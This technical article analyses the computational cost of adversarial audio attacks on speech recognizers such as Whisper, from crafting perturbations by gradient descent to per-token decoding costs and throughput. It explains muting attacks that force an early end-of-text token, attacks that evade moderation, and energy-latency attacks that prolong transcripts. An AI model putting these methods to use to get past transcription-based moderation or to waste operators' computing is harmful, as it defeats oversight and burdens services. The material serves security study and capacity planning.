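# The Computational Cost of Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems

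## Speech recognizers, adversarial audio and the two costs

Adversarial audio is sound altered so that a speech recognizer, software that turns speech into text, writes the wrong text, writes nothing, or keeps writing far longer than it should. The clip may sound unchanged to a listener. Recognizers caption videos, take commands for voice assistants and help screen uploaded recordings for banned content, so a false transcript can cause harm.

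Such an attack costs money for both the attacker and the operator of the target recognizer. The crafting cost is what the attacker spends to compute the altered audio, usually by running a recognizer hundreds or thousands of times. The serving cost is the arithmetic, time, memory and energy the operator spends to transcribe the clip. Since crafting consists mostly of running a recognizer, both costs depend on the length of the audio, the length of the transcript and the size of the model.

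### From sound to text

Much of the recent work attacks Whisper, a family of recognizers that OpenAI released in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how it processes audio. Whisper first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second, so five seconds of speech become 80,000 numbers. It then slides a 25-millisecond window over them in 10-millisecond steps and measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands at each step. This produces a spectrogram of 500 frames. A small convolutional stage halves the number of frames, and the encoder, a stack of Transformer layers, turns them into 250 vectors, each of which carries information about its own moment and the sound around it. Whisper works on 30-second segments, and a full segment has 3,000 frames and 1,500 vectors.

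The decoder writes the text from these vectors, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At step m it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the audio x and the tokens so far:

P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, the system appends the most probable token to the sequence and runs the decoder again. Beam search, a common alternative, keeps several candidate transcripts at once. A few special tokens at the start set the language and the task, and decoding stops when the decoder produces an end-of-text token. The decoder is autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on those before it. The steps therefore have to run in sequence, and a transcript of 200 tokens takes about ten times as many steps as one of 20. Because the length of the audio does not determine when the end-of-text token appears, operators set an output cap, the maximum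 number of tokens the decoder may write for one stretch of audio.

The first Whisper models ranged from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, with 4 to 32 layers each in the encoder and decoder. A later version, large-v3-turbo, keeps only 4 of the 32 decoder layers. *DiCoW* (2025) reports that this cut did little harm to performance. It reduces the compute needed for each token but does not limit the number of tokens.

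With connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the number of network steps depends instead on the length of the audio. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains the method for DeepSpeech, an older recognizer that splits audio into 50 frames per second. For each frame, the network outputs one probability distribution over the letters, the space and a blank symbol. The system then picks a label for every frame, merges runs of the same label and deletes the blanks, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Five seconds of audio yield 250 labels whatever the speaker says, and at most 250 characters. Carlini and Wagner built clips whose transcripts reached this limit of 50 characters per second. The transcripts were far too long for the sound, but the network took no more steps than it would on ordinary speech of the same duration.

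*SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls the two designs "static" and "dynamic" decoders. Both are widely used. Of the 78 open-source entries in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; figures as of March 2026), 44 have an autoregressive Transformer or a full language model as decoder and 26 use CTC, with a few hybrids counted twice. On the same graphics processor (GPU), Whisper Large v3 processed 146 seconds of audio per second of computing, and NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B processed 2,730. Their word error rates were almost equal, at 7.44% and 7.40%. The word error rate is the number of words that must be changed, added or deleted to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

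Part of that gap comes from the encoders, which also differ. Among models with Transformer or language-model decoders, those with a Conformer encoder, which mixes Transformer layers with convolutions, ran on average 3.77 times as fast as those with Whisper's encoder. The best CTC model in the comparison ranked 34th in accuracy, so an operator who wants accuracy has a reason to accept a decoder whose running time depends on its output.

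### Perturbations and their loudness

In the standard case, the attacker starts from a carrier clip x, adds a perturbation δ of the same length, and submits x + δ. One variant, from *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024), puts a 0.64-second segment before the carrier and leaves the speech unchanged.

Papers state loudness in decibels, but not always the same decibels. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, use the signal-to-noise ratio:

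SNR = 20 · (log₁₀‖x‖₂ − log₁₀‖δ‖₂)

Here ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, so the ratio compares the energy of the two signals over the whole clip. The carrier has ten times the amplitude of the perturbation at 20 dB and a hundred times at 40 dB, so a higher figure means a quieter attack. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the carrier. Their figures are negative, and −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak is about one thirty-fifth of the carrier's. The two measures cannot be converted into each other, because a single click has a high peak and almost no energy, while a steady hiss may have a low peak and much more energy. Results of "40 dB" and "−38 dB" therefore should not be ranked against each other.

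According to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), a person would typically struggle to notice the noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 to 25 dB. Carlini and Wagner liken −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and someone talking. These are rules of thumb, and neither formula models hearing. The same noise is easier to hear in a pause than under a voice, so some attackers perturb only the stretches that contain speech. Making the noise quieter also takes more computation. Both Carlini and Wagner and Olivier and Raj first let the attack succeed at a generous loudness limit, then tighten the limit and continue optimizing.

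### Four aims

The easiest goal for an attacker is to make the recognizer produce any wrong text. An attacker gains little from one misspelled word, so Carlini and Wagner thought this goal was hardly worth pursuing. But *TransferBreaker* (2026) considers transcripts bad enough to be useless, which could let an attacker evade moderation, keyword search, audit logs and compliance monitoring. Researchers score these attacks by the word error rate, which can exceed 100% if the recognizer inserts enough extra words. *TransferBreaker* also argues that these attacks are worth studying because a recognizer with a proven guarantee against every wrong transcript would also be safe from attacks that aim for a transcript the attacker chose.

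Making a recognizer output a chosen phrase is harder, because the transcript has to match word for word. Carlini and Wagner count an attempt as successful only if the transcript has no misspellings or extra characters. Olivier and Raj also require an exact match, along with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB.

An attacker may instead want an empty transcript. With CTC, the attacker has to change the output at every frame that carries speech to a blank or a space. With Whisper, the attacker has to change only one step, because the decoder stops and leaves the transcript empty if the first token after the opening ones is the end-of-text token. Raina and colleagues optimize for this result and point out that it could benefit speakers who want to keep their recordings from automated transcription, as well as uploaders who want to get past a moderator.

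The last aim is an over-long transcript, where the wrong text is only a means of raising the operator's costs. The attacker delays the end-of-text token as long as possible to keep the decoder running. Haque and colleagues introduced this attack for recognizers in 2023. It belongs to a wider class called energy-latency attacks. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces the class back to earlier work on text and images, including a case in which researchers slowed the responses of Microsoft Azure's translator by a factor of 6,000. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as "availability breakdown", separate from the "integrity violations" that make a model give false output. The first three aims are integrity violations. They leave the serving cost roughly unchanged, except that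 an empty transcript lowers it because the decoder stops after one step.

### What the attacker can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through the model. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. The assumption is more realistic for Whisper because anyone can download its weights. A service that runs an unmodified copy is therefore open to white-box attacks even if it publishes nothing itself.

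A black-box attacker lacks the target model's weights. Some black-box attackers can submit audio to the target and read the transcript, so they work by trial and error. Others prepare the attack without querying the target at all. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) studies this second group, who optimize the attack against a public substitute model and hope it also works on the target. NIST describes energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access, but most of the inference-time attacks that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list are white-box, including the one against speech recognizers.

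How the sound reaches the recognizer also matters. An uploaded file arrives with its samples unchanged. If the attacker has to play the clip through a loudspeaker, as *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes for systems that verify a speaker's identity, the signal crosses a room and a microphone digitizes it again, which can weaken or distort a delicate perturbation. Early physical attacks compensated with louder perturbations. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) cites an earlier attack whose signal-to-noise ratio was below 2 dB in every case, so the perturbation was nearly as strong as the carrier or stronger. Olivier and Raj worked only on digital files, and judged in 2022 that their attacks could not yet work over the air as people speak.

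### Gradient descent on the input

Attackers who have the weights mostly use gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, but they adjust the audio and keep the weights fixed. They run the model on x + δ and compute a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the one they want. They then work backwards through the decoder, the encoder and the spectrogram to find how a small change in each of the 80,000 samples would change the loss. They adjust all the samples slightly to reduce it, shrink δ if it exceeds the loudness limit, and repeat. The loss depends on the attacker's goal. To get a target phrase, the attacker lowers the loss against that phrase; to get any wrong text, he raises the loss against the correct transcript; and to get an over-long transcript, he lowers the probability of the end-of-text token. This is why, as Brachemi Meftah and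 colleagues note, changing the objective turns many attacks on accuracy into attacks on cost. Each round takes one forward and one backward run of the model, so the crafting cost is about the number of rounds times the compute for those two runs.

### Units, payers and how often they pay

Researchers measure the computation needed to craft a white-box attack in rounds and in GPU time. For example, one of Olivier and Raj's attacks took two minutes per clip on a single A100. For a black-box attacker who works by trial and error, the natural unit is the query, which is one submission to the service. The attacker may have to pay a fee for queries, and the operator has to run a transcription for every query. An attacker who uses a substitute model does all the crafting computation on their own hardware and sends no queries until the clip is ready.

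Serving cost can be measured in more units. Counts of arithmetic operations or output tokens do not depend on the hardware, but latency (the wait for the transcript) and throughput do. The choice of unit can change how severe an attack appears. The amplification factor is the serving cost of an adversarial clip divided by that of the unaltered clip. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked speech language models, which answer spoken input instead of transcribing it. On the smaller of their two main models, average output grew from 198 to 942 tokens, under a cap of 1,024, while peak GPU memory rose from 8.89 to 10.78 gigabytes. The amplification factor is therefore 4.7 in tokens but 1.2 in memory.

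The attacker incurs the crafting cost once per piece of adversarial audio, while the operator incurs the serving cost on every request. If a clip takes two minutes of GPU time to craft and is submitted a thousand times, the crafting time averages 0.12 seconds per submission. This saving matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to waste the operator's computing, but much less to one who needs a single recording to get past a filter once, since that one submission requires the full two minutes. A universal perturbation, one piece of adversarial audio that works on many carrier clips, similarly spreads the crafting cost over different recordings. Raina and colleagues chose this method because nobody can optimize a new segment for speech that the speaker hasn't yet uttered.

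Who pays for a long transcript depends on how the service bills. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives separate prices for input and output tokens for gpt-4o-transcribe, with an estimate of $0.006 per minute of audio, but only a per-minute price of $0.0045 for gpt-transcribe. OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-Whisper* page lists a price of $0.017 per minute of audio, regardless of the text, and a maximum of 2,000 output tokens. Under per-minute billing, the operator pays for unnecessary tokens up to the cap, whereas under per-token billing the account holder pays for them. The account holder may be the attacker or a business that passes on recordings from strangers.

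## What it costs to transcribe a clip

The computation needed to transcribe a clip depends partly on the audio and partly on the transcript. In a recognizer such as Whisper, the encoder does most of the arithmetic but the decoder takes most of the time. An over-long transcript therefore adds little to the total arithmetic but a lot to the running time.

### Operations in the encoder

Nearly all the arithmetic in a Transformer is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × p matrix takes 2mkp operations: mkp multiplications and mkp additions. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) applies this rule to a standard Transformer layer. Suppose the layer processes n positions, each a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width.

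The layer begins with attention, which lets each position draw on the others. It multiplies every vector by three d × d matrices to get a query, a key and a value, at a cost of 6nd² operations. It then compares every query with every key (2n²d) and uses the scores as weights to average the values (2n²d). A fourth d × d matrix turns the result into the output of the attention block (2nd²). A feed-forward block then widens each vector to 4d numbers and narrows it back to d, which takes another 16nd². The total for one layer is

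24nd² + 4n²d = 24nd² · (1 + n/6d)

The first term grows linearly with the input length n, and the second grows with n². They are equal when n is six times the model's width d, so for a wide model the quadratic term matters only when the input is long.

Radford and colleagues give Whisper large 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers, each with a width of 1,280. A full 30-second window has 1,500 positions, so the linear term comes to 59.0 billion operations per layer and the quadratic term to 11.5 billion, for a total of 2.26 trillion over the 32 encoder layers. The quadratic term is only 16% of this total. It would exceed the linear term beyond 7,680 positions, or about two and a half minutes of audio, which Whisper never processes at once. The convolutional stage before the encoder adds less than 1%.

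### Operations per token, and the key-value cache

A decoder layer has the same two blocks as an encoder layer, plus a cross-attention block that brings in information from the audio. Each step processes one new token. Attention over the text computes a query, a key, a value and an output for that token, which takes 8d² operations. Cross-attention computes only a query and an output, which takes 4d², because its keys and values come from the encoder's vectors and don't change between steps. The feed-forward block takes 16d², for a total of 28d² per layer.

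The layer also has to compare and average over the n audio positions (4nd) and over the m tokens of text so far (4md). After the last layer, the decoder computes a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary (2dV). With L layers, one step costs

L · (28d² + 4nd + 4md) + 2dV

The configuration file for a copy of Whisper large on Hugging Face, which hosts open models, lists a vocabulary of 51,865 tokens and room for 448 text positions. For each token, the 28d² terms come to 1.47 billion operations, attention over the audio to 0.25 billion and the vocabulary scores to 0.13 billion. Attention over the text starts near zero and reaches 0.07 billion at the last position, so a token takes between 1.85 and 1.92 billion operations in total. A transcript can't use all 448 positions, because they also have to hold the opening tokens and any text carried over from the previous window.

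This count assumes that the decoder stores the keys and values it has already computed in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the decoder would reprocess all the text so far at every step, so a 100-token transcript would require processing 5,050 tokens. It would also recompute the keys and values of the audio at every step, instead of once per window. That takes 4nd² operations per layer, or 0.31 trillion across all the layers of Whisper large, about 170 times as many as processing the token itself.

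The cache uses memory in exchange. All decoder layers attend to the same encoder output, but *EL-Attention* (2021) points out that each layer needs its own cache because each has its own weight matrices. For Whisper large at 16-bit precision, the keys and values of one window take 246 megabytes, and each text token adds 0.16 megabytes.

Each window requires a fixed 2.59 trillion operations for the encoder, the convolutions, and the keys and values of the audio. A transcript of 100 tokens adds 0.19 trillion, and one that fills all 448 positions adds 0.84 trillion. An attacker who lengthens a transcript from 100 tokens to the limit therefore increases the operator's computation by only about 24%.

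### Why the decoder takes longer

The time it takes to transcribe a clip also depends on how much data the GPU has to read from memory. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) explains that in training, the correct output is known in advance, so the model can process all its positions in parallel. During transcription, the steps have to run one after another, and at each step the GPU has to fetch the decoder's weights from memory again. For Whisper large, these are 14d² weights per layer plus the vocabulary matrix, 800 million in all, or 1.6 gigabytes in 16 bits. This count excludes the matrices that produce the keys and values for the audio, which are not used after the first step. The GPU also has to read the 0.25 gigabytes of cached keys and values for the audio at each step.

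One decoder step reads about 1.85 gigabytes to perform about 1.85 billion operations, or one operation per byte. The figures match because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. The encoder reads its 1.26 gigabytes of weights once per window and applies them to 1,500 positions, which gives roughly 1,800 operations per byte, ignoring intermediate results. A processor spends its time waiting for data when this ratio is too low, and *EL-Attention* puts the threshold at ten to a hundred operations per byte for the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU. The decoder is far below that range, so it would spend its time waiting for data, unlike the encoder, which is far above it.

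On a GPU that can perform 300 trillion operations and read 2 trillion bytes per second, roughly the rated peaks of NVIDIA's A100, the fixed work on a window would take 8.6 milliseconds and each token 0.93 milliseconds. After about nine tokens, decoding would take longer than the fixed work. A transcript of 100 tokens would take about 100 milliseconds in all, and one of 448 tokens about 430. The longer transcript requires only 24% more arithmetic but takes more than four times as long. These are best-case figures, since no program reaches both peaks, and *EL-Attention* notes that latency also slows decoding because each instruction does so little work.

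Shazeer timed a six-layer translation model on a Google TPU, a processor built for neural networks, using 1,024 sequences, each with 128 input and 128 output tokens. The encoder took 1.7 microseconds per token and the decoder took 46. When he changed the attention blocks so that all their parallel "heads" shared one set of keys and values, the decoder's time fell to 3.8 microseconds per token, with little loss of translation quality. Both versions did the same order of arithmetic, so most of the original decoder's time had gone into loading the cached keys and values.

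In *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models* (2025), Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues profiled NVIDIA's Canary-1B, which has 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, and found that the decoder took most of the computing time. When they cut the decoder to 4 layers, removing about 340 million parameters, throughput on one GPU rose from 345 to 1,097 seconds of audio per second. They then added 8 encoder layers, with about 200 million parameters, to recover the lost accuracy, and throughput fell only to 992.

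After somewhat longer training, the final model had a word error rate of 6.35%, lower than the original Canary-1B's 6.54%. The small decoder initially made translation worse, but the larger encoder more than made up for the loss.

### Short clips and long recordings

Whisper pads short clips with silence to 30 seconds, so its encoder does the same work for a five-second command as for half a minute of speech. A shorter clip takes less computation only because it usually has fewer words to decode. Each 30-second window takes a fixed 2.59 trillion operations, and a 31-second clip needs two windows. For long recordings, this fixed computation grows roughly in proportion to length. An hour of audio fills 120 windows and takes 310 trillion operations before decoding.

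The real number of windows can be higher, because it depends partly on Whisper's transcript. As Radford and colleagues describe, the model writes timestamps along with the words, and the program uses them to decide how far to move the window. If a sentence runs past the end of one window, the next window begins at the start of that sentence, so the two overlap. The program also has to process a recording's windows in order rather than in parallel.

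*WhisperX* (Bain, Huh and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction. A small separate model first finds the stretches that contain speech. The program then cuts long stretches at their quietest point, merges short ones into pieces of about 30 seconds, and transcribes the pieces independently. On an NVIDIA A40, transcribing one piece at a time was 2.7 times as fast as running Whisper through the whole recording, partly because the recognizer no longer processed long silences. Transcribing 32 pieces at a time was 11.8 times as fast.

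In the same experiments, padding reduced both speedups. They fell to 2.1 and 7.9 when Bain and colleagues merged speech only up to 15 seconds, which left about half of each window empty. Accuracy also depends on where the audio is cut. Processing 32 windows at once without first detecting speech raised the word error rate on TED talks from 10.5% to 78.8%.

Some recognizers let the encoder attend over a whole recording instead of cutting it into windows. Many of them use FastConformer, an encoder that reduces each second of audio to 12.5 positions, compared with Whisper's 50. With a width of 1,024, the quadratic term overtakes the linear one at 6,144 positions, or a little over eight minutes of audio. The convolutions in a Conformer layer add linear work that the standard formula leaves out, so the real crossover may come somewhat later.

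This design needs little compute for clips shorter than eight minutes. By the standard formula, one of its layers performs about a seventh as many operations on 30 seconds of audio as a layer of Whisper large. The amount of computation grows quickly for longer clips. An hour of audio processed in a single pass has 45,000 positions, and each layer performs almost eight times as many operations as it would if the hour were split into 30-second windows. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), which describes two NVIDIA recognizers, names full attention in the encoder as a frequent bottleneck, especially with long audio.

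Whisper processes audio in fixed-length windows, so an attacker who sends twice as much audio roughly doubles the operator's computation. An encoder that attends over the whole file needs more computation for one very long file than for the same audio in pieces, so an attacker can exploit it by sending long files, without altering the audio.

### Model size and the place of the layers

The formulas also give the compute needed to run the other Whisper models. The figures in the table are for a full window, the multilingual vocabulary and an almost empty transcript.

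| Model | Layers (encoder / decoder) | Width | Encoder operations per window | Decoder operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 4 / 4 | 384 | 0.035 trillion | 0.07 billion |
| base | 6 / 6 | 512 | 0.084 trillion | 0.12 billion |
| small | 12 / 12 | 768 | 0.34 trillion | 0.33 billion |
| medium | 24 / 24 | 1,024 | 1.13 trillion | 0.96 billion |
| large | 32 / 32 | 1,280 | 2.26 trillion | 1.85 billion |
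| large-v3-turbo | 32 / 4 | 1,280 | 2.26 trillion | 0.35 billion |

The last column can also be read as the gigabytes fetched per step when the GPU handles one clip at a time. Compute rises only roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Whisper large has 40 times as many parameters as tiny, but its encoder does 64 times as much work per window and its decoder only 28 times as much per token. In tiny, calculating the vocabulary scores takes about 60% of the compute per token, and that part grows only with the model's width.

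OpenAI's *Model card* lists 798 million parameters for turbo, about half as many as for large, and nearly all of the difference is in the decoder. Turbo has one-eighth as many decoder layers, but its computation per token falls only by a factor of 5.3 because calculating the vocabulary scores takes as much work as before. On the idealized GPU, extending a transcript from 100 tokens to 448 adds about 330 milliseconds on Whisper large and about 60 on turbo. The amplification factor in time falls only from a little over four to about 3.4, because turbo also transcribes the unaltered clip faster. An operator who switches to turbo therefore reduces the time an attack adds but remains exposed to the same kind of attack.

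According to *Hybrid Decoding* (2025), training a smaller copy of the model, as was done for Distil-Whisper, barely increases speed once the decoder is down to four layers. *Hybrid Decoding* instead reduces the number of decoding steps. A quick first pass produces a transcript, and the Transformer decoder corrects only selected parts. This roughly doubled the speed of even four-layer models without loss of accuracy.

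### Batches and beams

A GPU that fetches 1.6 gigabytes of weights to generate one token can use them for other clips at the same time, so operators group clips into batches and run each decoding step for the whole batch. The clips share the weights, but each has its own cache. For Whisper large, a step with 64 clips reads 1.6 gigabytes of weights and 15.7 gigabytes of cached audio, or 0.27 gigabytes per clip, compared with 1.85 for a clip processed alone.

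In batches of more than about seven clips, the caches take up more memory than the weights, and no batch size could cut memory traffic per token by more than a factor of 7.5. Shazeer's analysis has the same form. It puts the ratio of memory access to arithmetic on the order of n/d + 1/b, where b is the batch size, so a bigger batch shrinks only the second term. *FiDO* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a text model with very long inputs, where cross-attention slows the decoder because every step has to load the keys and values of the whole input.

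The *WhisperX* measurements allow a rough check. Increasing the batch from one piece to 32 raised the speed from 2.7 to 11.8 times the baseline, a 4.4-fold gain. The idealized GPU, with 100 tokens per window, gives a 4.3-fold gain. The assumptions are too rough to expect such close agreement, but it suggests that the formulas capture the main effect, which is that speed increases much less than batch size.

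Batching also makes the computation spent on a clip depend on the other clips in its batch, because the software pads shorter clips to match the longest. Żelasko and colleagues point out that a speech model has to process padding in both the audio and the text. In their training runs with a fixed batch size, 57% of the audio and 59% of the transcript positions were padding. Some batches ran out of memory because they contained an unusually long transcript.

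A simple server has the same problem in use, because a batch is not finished until its longest transcript is. One clip that runs to 448 tokens would delay the 63 ordinary clips in its batch, unless the server returns each transcript as soon as it ends and starts a new clip in its place. An attack on one clip can therefore slow down other customers' requests, and that clip's amplification factor does not include this delay.

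Beam search multiplies the decoder's work by the number of candidate transcripts. Radford and colleagues used five beams for long recordings, mainly to reduce repetition loops. The average word error rate over seven collections of long recordings fell from 11.0% to 10.6%, although it rose slightly on TED talks. The added time depends on how busy the GPU is. With one clip, the five candidates share the weights, and by the figures above a step reads at most about one and a half times as much data. A large batch leaves the GPU no spare capacity. In Shazeer's test with 1,024 sequences, four beams raised the decoder's time per token from 46 to 203 microseconds, slightly more than fourfold. Whisper's long-form procedure can also decode a window again when the first result looks poor, which repeats the decoder's work for that window.

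### Transducers and language models

A transducer is a compromise between CTC and a full autoregressive decoder. It goes through the encoder's positions in order, and at each one a small network either outputs a token or moves to the next position. Each step depends on earlier tokens, so the steps must run in sequence, but each takes very little compute. The number of steps is about the number of positions plus the number of tokens. A newer variant, the token-and-duration transducer, also predicts how many positions to skip, so it needs fewer steps.

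Recognizers built on large language models feed the encoder's vectors to the language model as though they were the beginning of a text, and the language model continues with the transcript. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) describes one example, Qwen2-Audio, which joins the encoder of Whisper large-v3 to a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Each parameter in such a decoder takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per position. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 14 billion operations per token and, when transcribing a single clip, has to read 14 gigabytes at each step. That is more than seven times the figure for Whisper large, and the same factor applies to every unnecessary token.

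The language model also has to process the audio before it can write anything. If the encoder passes on 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of audio, this takes 21 trillion operations, about eight times the fixed computation of Whisper large. With 375 vectors it takes 5 trillion, so developers have a strong reason to compress the audio first. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared five recognizers of this kind, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and graded their compression from low (Qwen3-ASR) to high (IBM's Granite-Speech, where a small network called a Q-former condenses the audio). Stronger compression may make recognizers less reliable. Blanking out parts of the recording raised word error rates more in the Granite models, which compress the audio strongly, than in Qwen3-ASR 1.7B.

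### Measured speeds

The Open ASR Leaderboard has the most useful throughput measurements. Srivastav and colleagues ran all the open models on an 80 GB A100 GPU in batches of 64 clips, or fewer if memory ran short. The table gives seconds of English audio transcribed per second of computing. Short clips last up to 30 seconds, and the long recordings include full earnings calls and interviews.

| Recognizer | Encoder | Decoder | Short clips | Long recordings |
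|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | FastConformer | token-and-duration transducer | 3,330 | 1,000 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | FastConformer | CTC | 2,730 | 2,790 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | FastConformer | Transformer | 525 | 418 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | FastConformer | language model | 418 | 16.1 |
| Distil-Whisper Large v3.5 | Whisper | Transformer | 202 | 156 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | Whisper | Transformer | 200 | 148 |
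| Whisper Large v3 | Whisper | Transformer | 146 | 68.6 |

The speed ranking on short clips matches what the formulas predict. CTC and the transducer, which avoid a large sequential decoder, are several times as fast as the rest. Cohere's recognizer was also the most accurate in the comparison, with a word error rate of 5.42%, so high accuracy does not require a slow model.

Meta's Omnilingual family allows a cleaner comparison because it includes both kinds of decoder in versions labelled 7B. On the leaderboard's multilingual test, the CTC version processed 155 seconds of audio per second and the autoregressive version processed 21.2, but the autoregressive version had a lower word error rate (4.39% against 5.84%).

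Turbo was 1.4 times as fast as Whisper Large v3 on short clips and 2.2 times as fast on long recordings, a smaller gain than its computation per token would suggest. Padding is a plausible explanation. A short clip is padded to fill the encoder's window but yields few tokens, so turbo's faster decoding saves little time. On the idealized GPU with batches of 64, turbo would be about 1.5 times as fast at 25 tokens per window and 2.4 times as fast at 100. This explanation is uncertain because Srivastav and colleagues do not break the time down, and recognizers differ in how they divide up long audio.

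Model size affects speed less than the operation count implies. IBM's Granite Speech 3.3 comes in versions with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters. The larger transcribed 145 seconds of audio per second and the smaller 271, so having four times the parameters reduced speed by less than half. Ginjala and colleagues report that the two Granite models in their test share one encoder, and the encoding work does not grow with the language model. The slowest model in the published extract of the short-clip results, Mistral's Voxtral Small with 24 billion parameters, still transcribed 54 seconds of audio per second.

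On long recordings, Parakeet CTC kept its speed, while Parakeet TDT lost more than two thirds of its speed. Both use the same type of encoder, so quadratic attention alone can't explain the drop unless the two models split the audio differently. Canary Qwen slowed down by a factor of 26. The caches for long inputs may have forced much smaller batches, but this is a guess.

The formulas greatly overestimate absolute transcription speed. With Whisper large, the idealized GPU would transcribe full windows at more than 1,300 times the speed of speech in batches of 64, and at about 300 times one by one. The leaderboard lists speeds of 146 times for short clips and 68.6 times for long recordings. Padding explains part of the gap on short clips, and software overhead and waiting within batches probably explain much of the rest. The formulas are a better guide to how computation changes with length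 and size than to how many GPUs an operator needs.

An autoregressive decoder slows down as the transcript gets longer, and *Hybrid Decoding* notes that the speed gap between such decoders and CTC or transducers widens with the number of output tokens. The leaderboard measured throughput on ordinary recordings, so an operator who plans capacity from its figure of 146 is assuming that nobody sends audio with an abnormally long transcript.

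## Transcripts that run on, by accident and by attack

Speech recognition systems can produce abnormally long transcripts even when nobody is attacking them. Whisper's decoder sometimes gets stuck in a repetition loop, writing the same words over and over instead of stopping. Whisper also writes sentences for recordings that contain no speech. An attacker who wants an over-long transcript tries to cause such failures deliberately, so the rate at which they occur without an attack is a baseline for judging the attacks.

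### Text without speech

The largest test of these accidents ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 sound files without speech (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*). The files included recordings of animals, machines and weather, as well as artificial noise and silence. The correct transcript was always empty, but the model wrote words for 40.3% of the files. Loops appeared in 9.1% of those transcripts, or 3.7% of all files.

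Most of the invented text was short. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of it, and Barański and colleagues point to Whisper's training on video transcripts as a strong factor. A phrase of two or three tokens costs the operator less than ordinary speech, so invented text affects serving cost mainly when it loops.

The length of the recording also affected how often text was invented. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of the files to fixed lengths and found invented text in 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. Loops appeared in 0.7% of the invented transcripts at one second and 9.6% at thirty seconds.

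*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports higher rates of invented text for the same model. Large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sound. Counting a lone full stop as output raises the rate to 100% in all three groups. Published rates can therefore differ widely just because researchers treat punctuation differently.

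Zolkepli also tested 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice. They came from a pool of audio on which a recognizer had already failed, so it is unsurprising that Large-v3 wrote words for 99.9% of them. It looped, repeating a token six or more times in a row, on only 0.8%.

### Loops in recordings with speech

Whisper loops more often when a recording contains long stretches of non-speech sound as well as speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken clips, averaging ten seconds, that Whisper transcribed correctly, and added non-speech sound before the speech, after it or on both sides. With one second of added sound, about 0.3% of the files produced a loop. The share rose to 9% with ten seconds, 22% with twenty and 34% with thirty. These sounds were not optimized against the model. Longer files also need more windows, so part of the extra computation would occur even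 without a loop.

Speech that contains real repetition can also set off a loop. Zolkepli built 1,440 clips in which a known unit of speech repeats a known number of times, and divided the number of repeats in the transcript by the true number. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00 for large-v3 and 18.3 for large-v3-turbo, so in about one clip in twenty, turbo's transcript repeated the unit at least 18 times as often as the speech did. Two versions of Whisper that a Malaysian group had fine-tuned on Malay speech were worse, at 55.0 and 73.3.

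Turbo also looped more often on ordinary speech, in 4.7% of clips from a test in 58 languages, compared with 0.9% for large-v3. It therefore produces unnecessary tokens more often, though its small decoder needs less computation for each one. If an ordinary window yields 100 tokens and every looping clip runs to Whisper's limit of 448 positions, the average transcript would be 3% longer than without loops on large-v3 and 16% longer on turbo. Real loops may stop sooner, so these are upper estimates.

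Ginjala and colleagues provoked loops by silencing 30% of the audio, spread over several gaps, in about 26,470 recorded sentences. They then counted the words that each recognizer inserted.

| Recognizer | Inserted words | Share from loops |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 10,187 | 49–57% (range for both Granite models) |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 7,689 | 49–57% (range for both Granite models) |
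| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1,353 | 3% |

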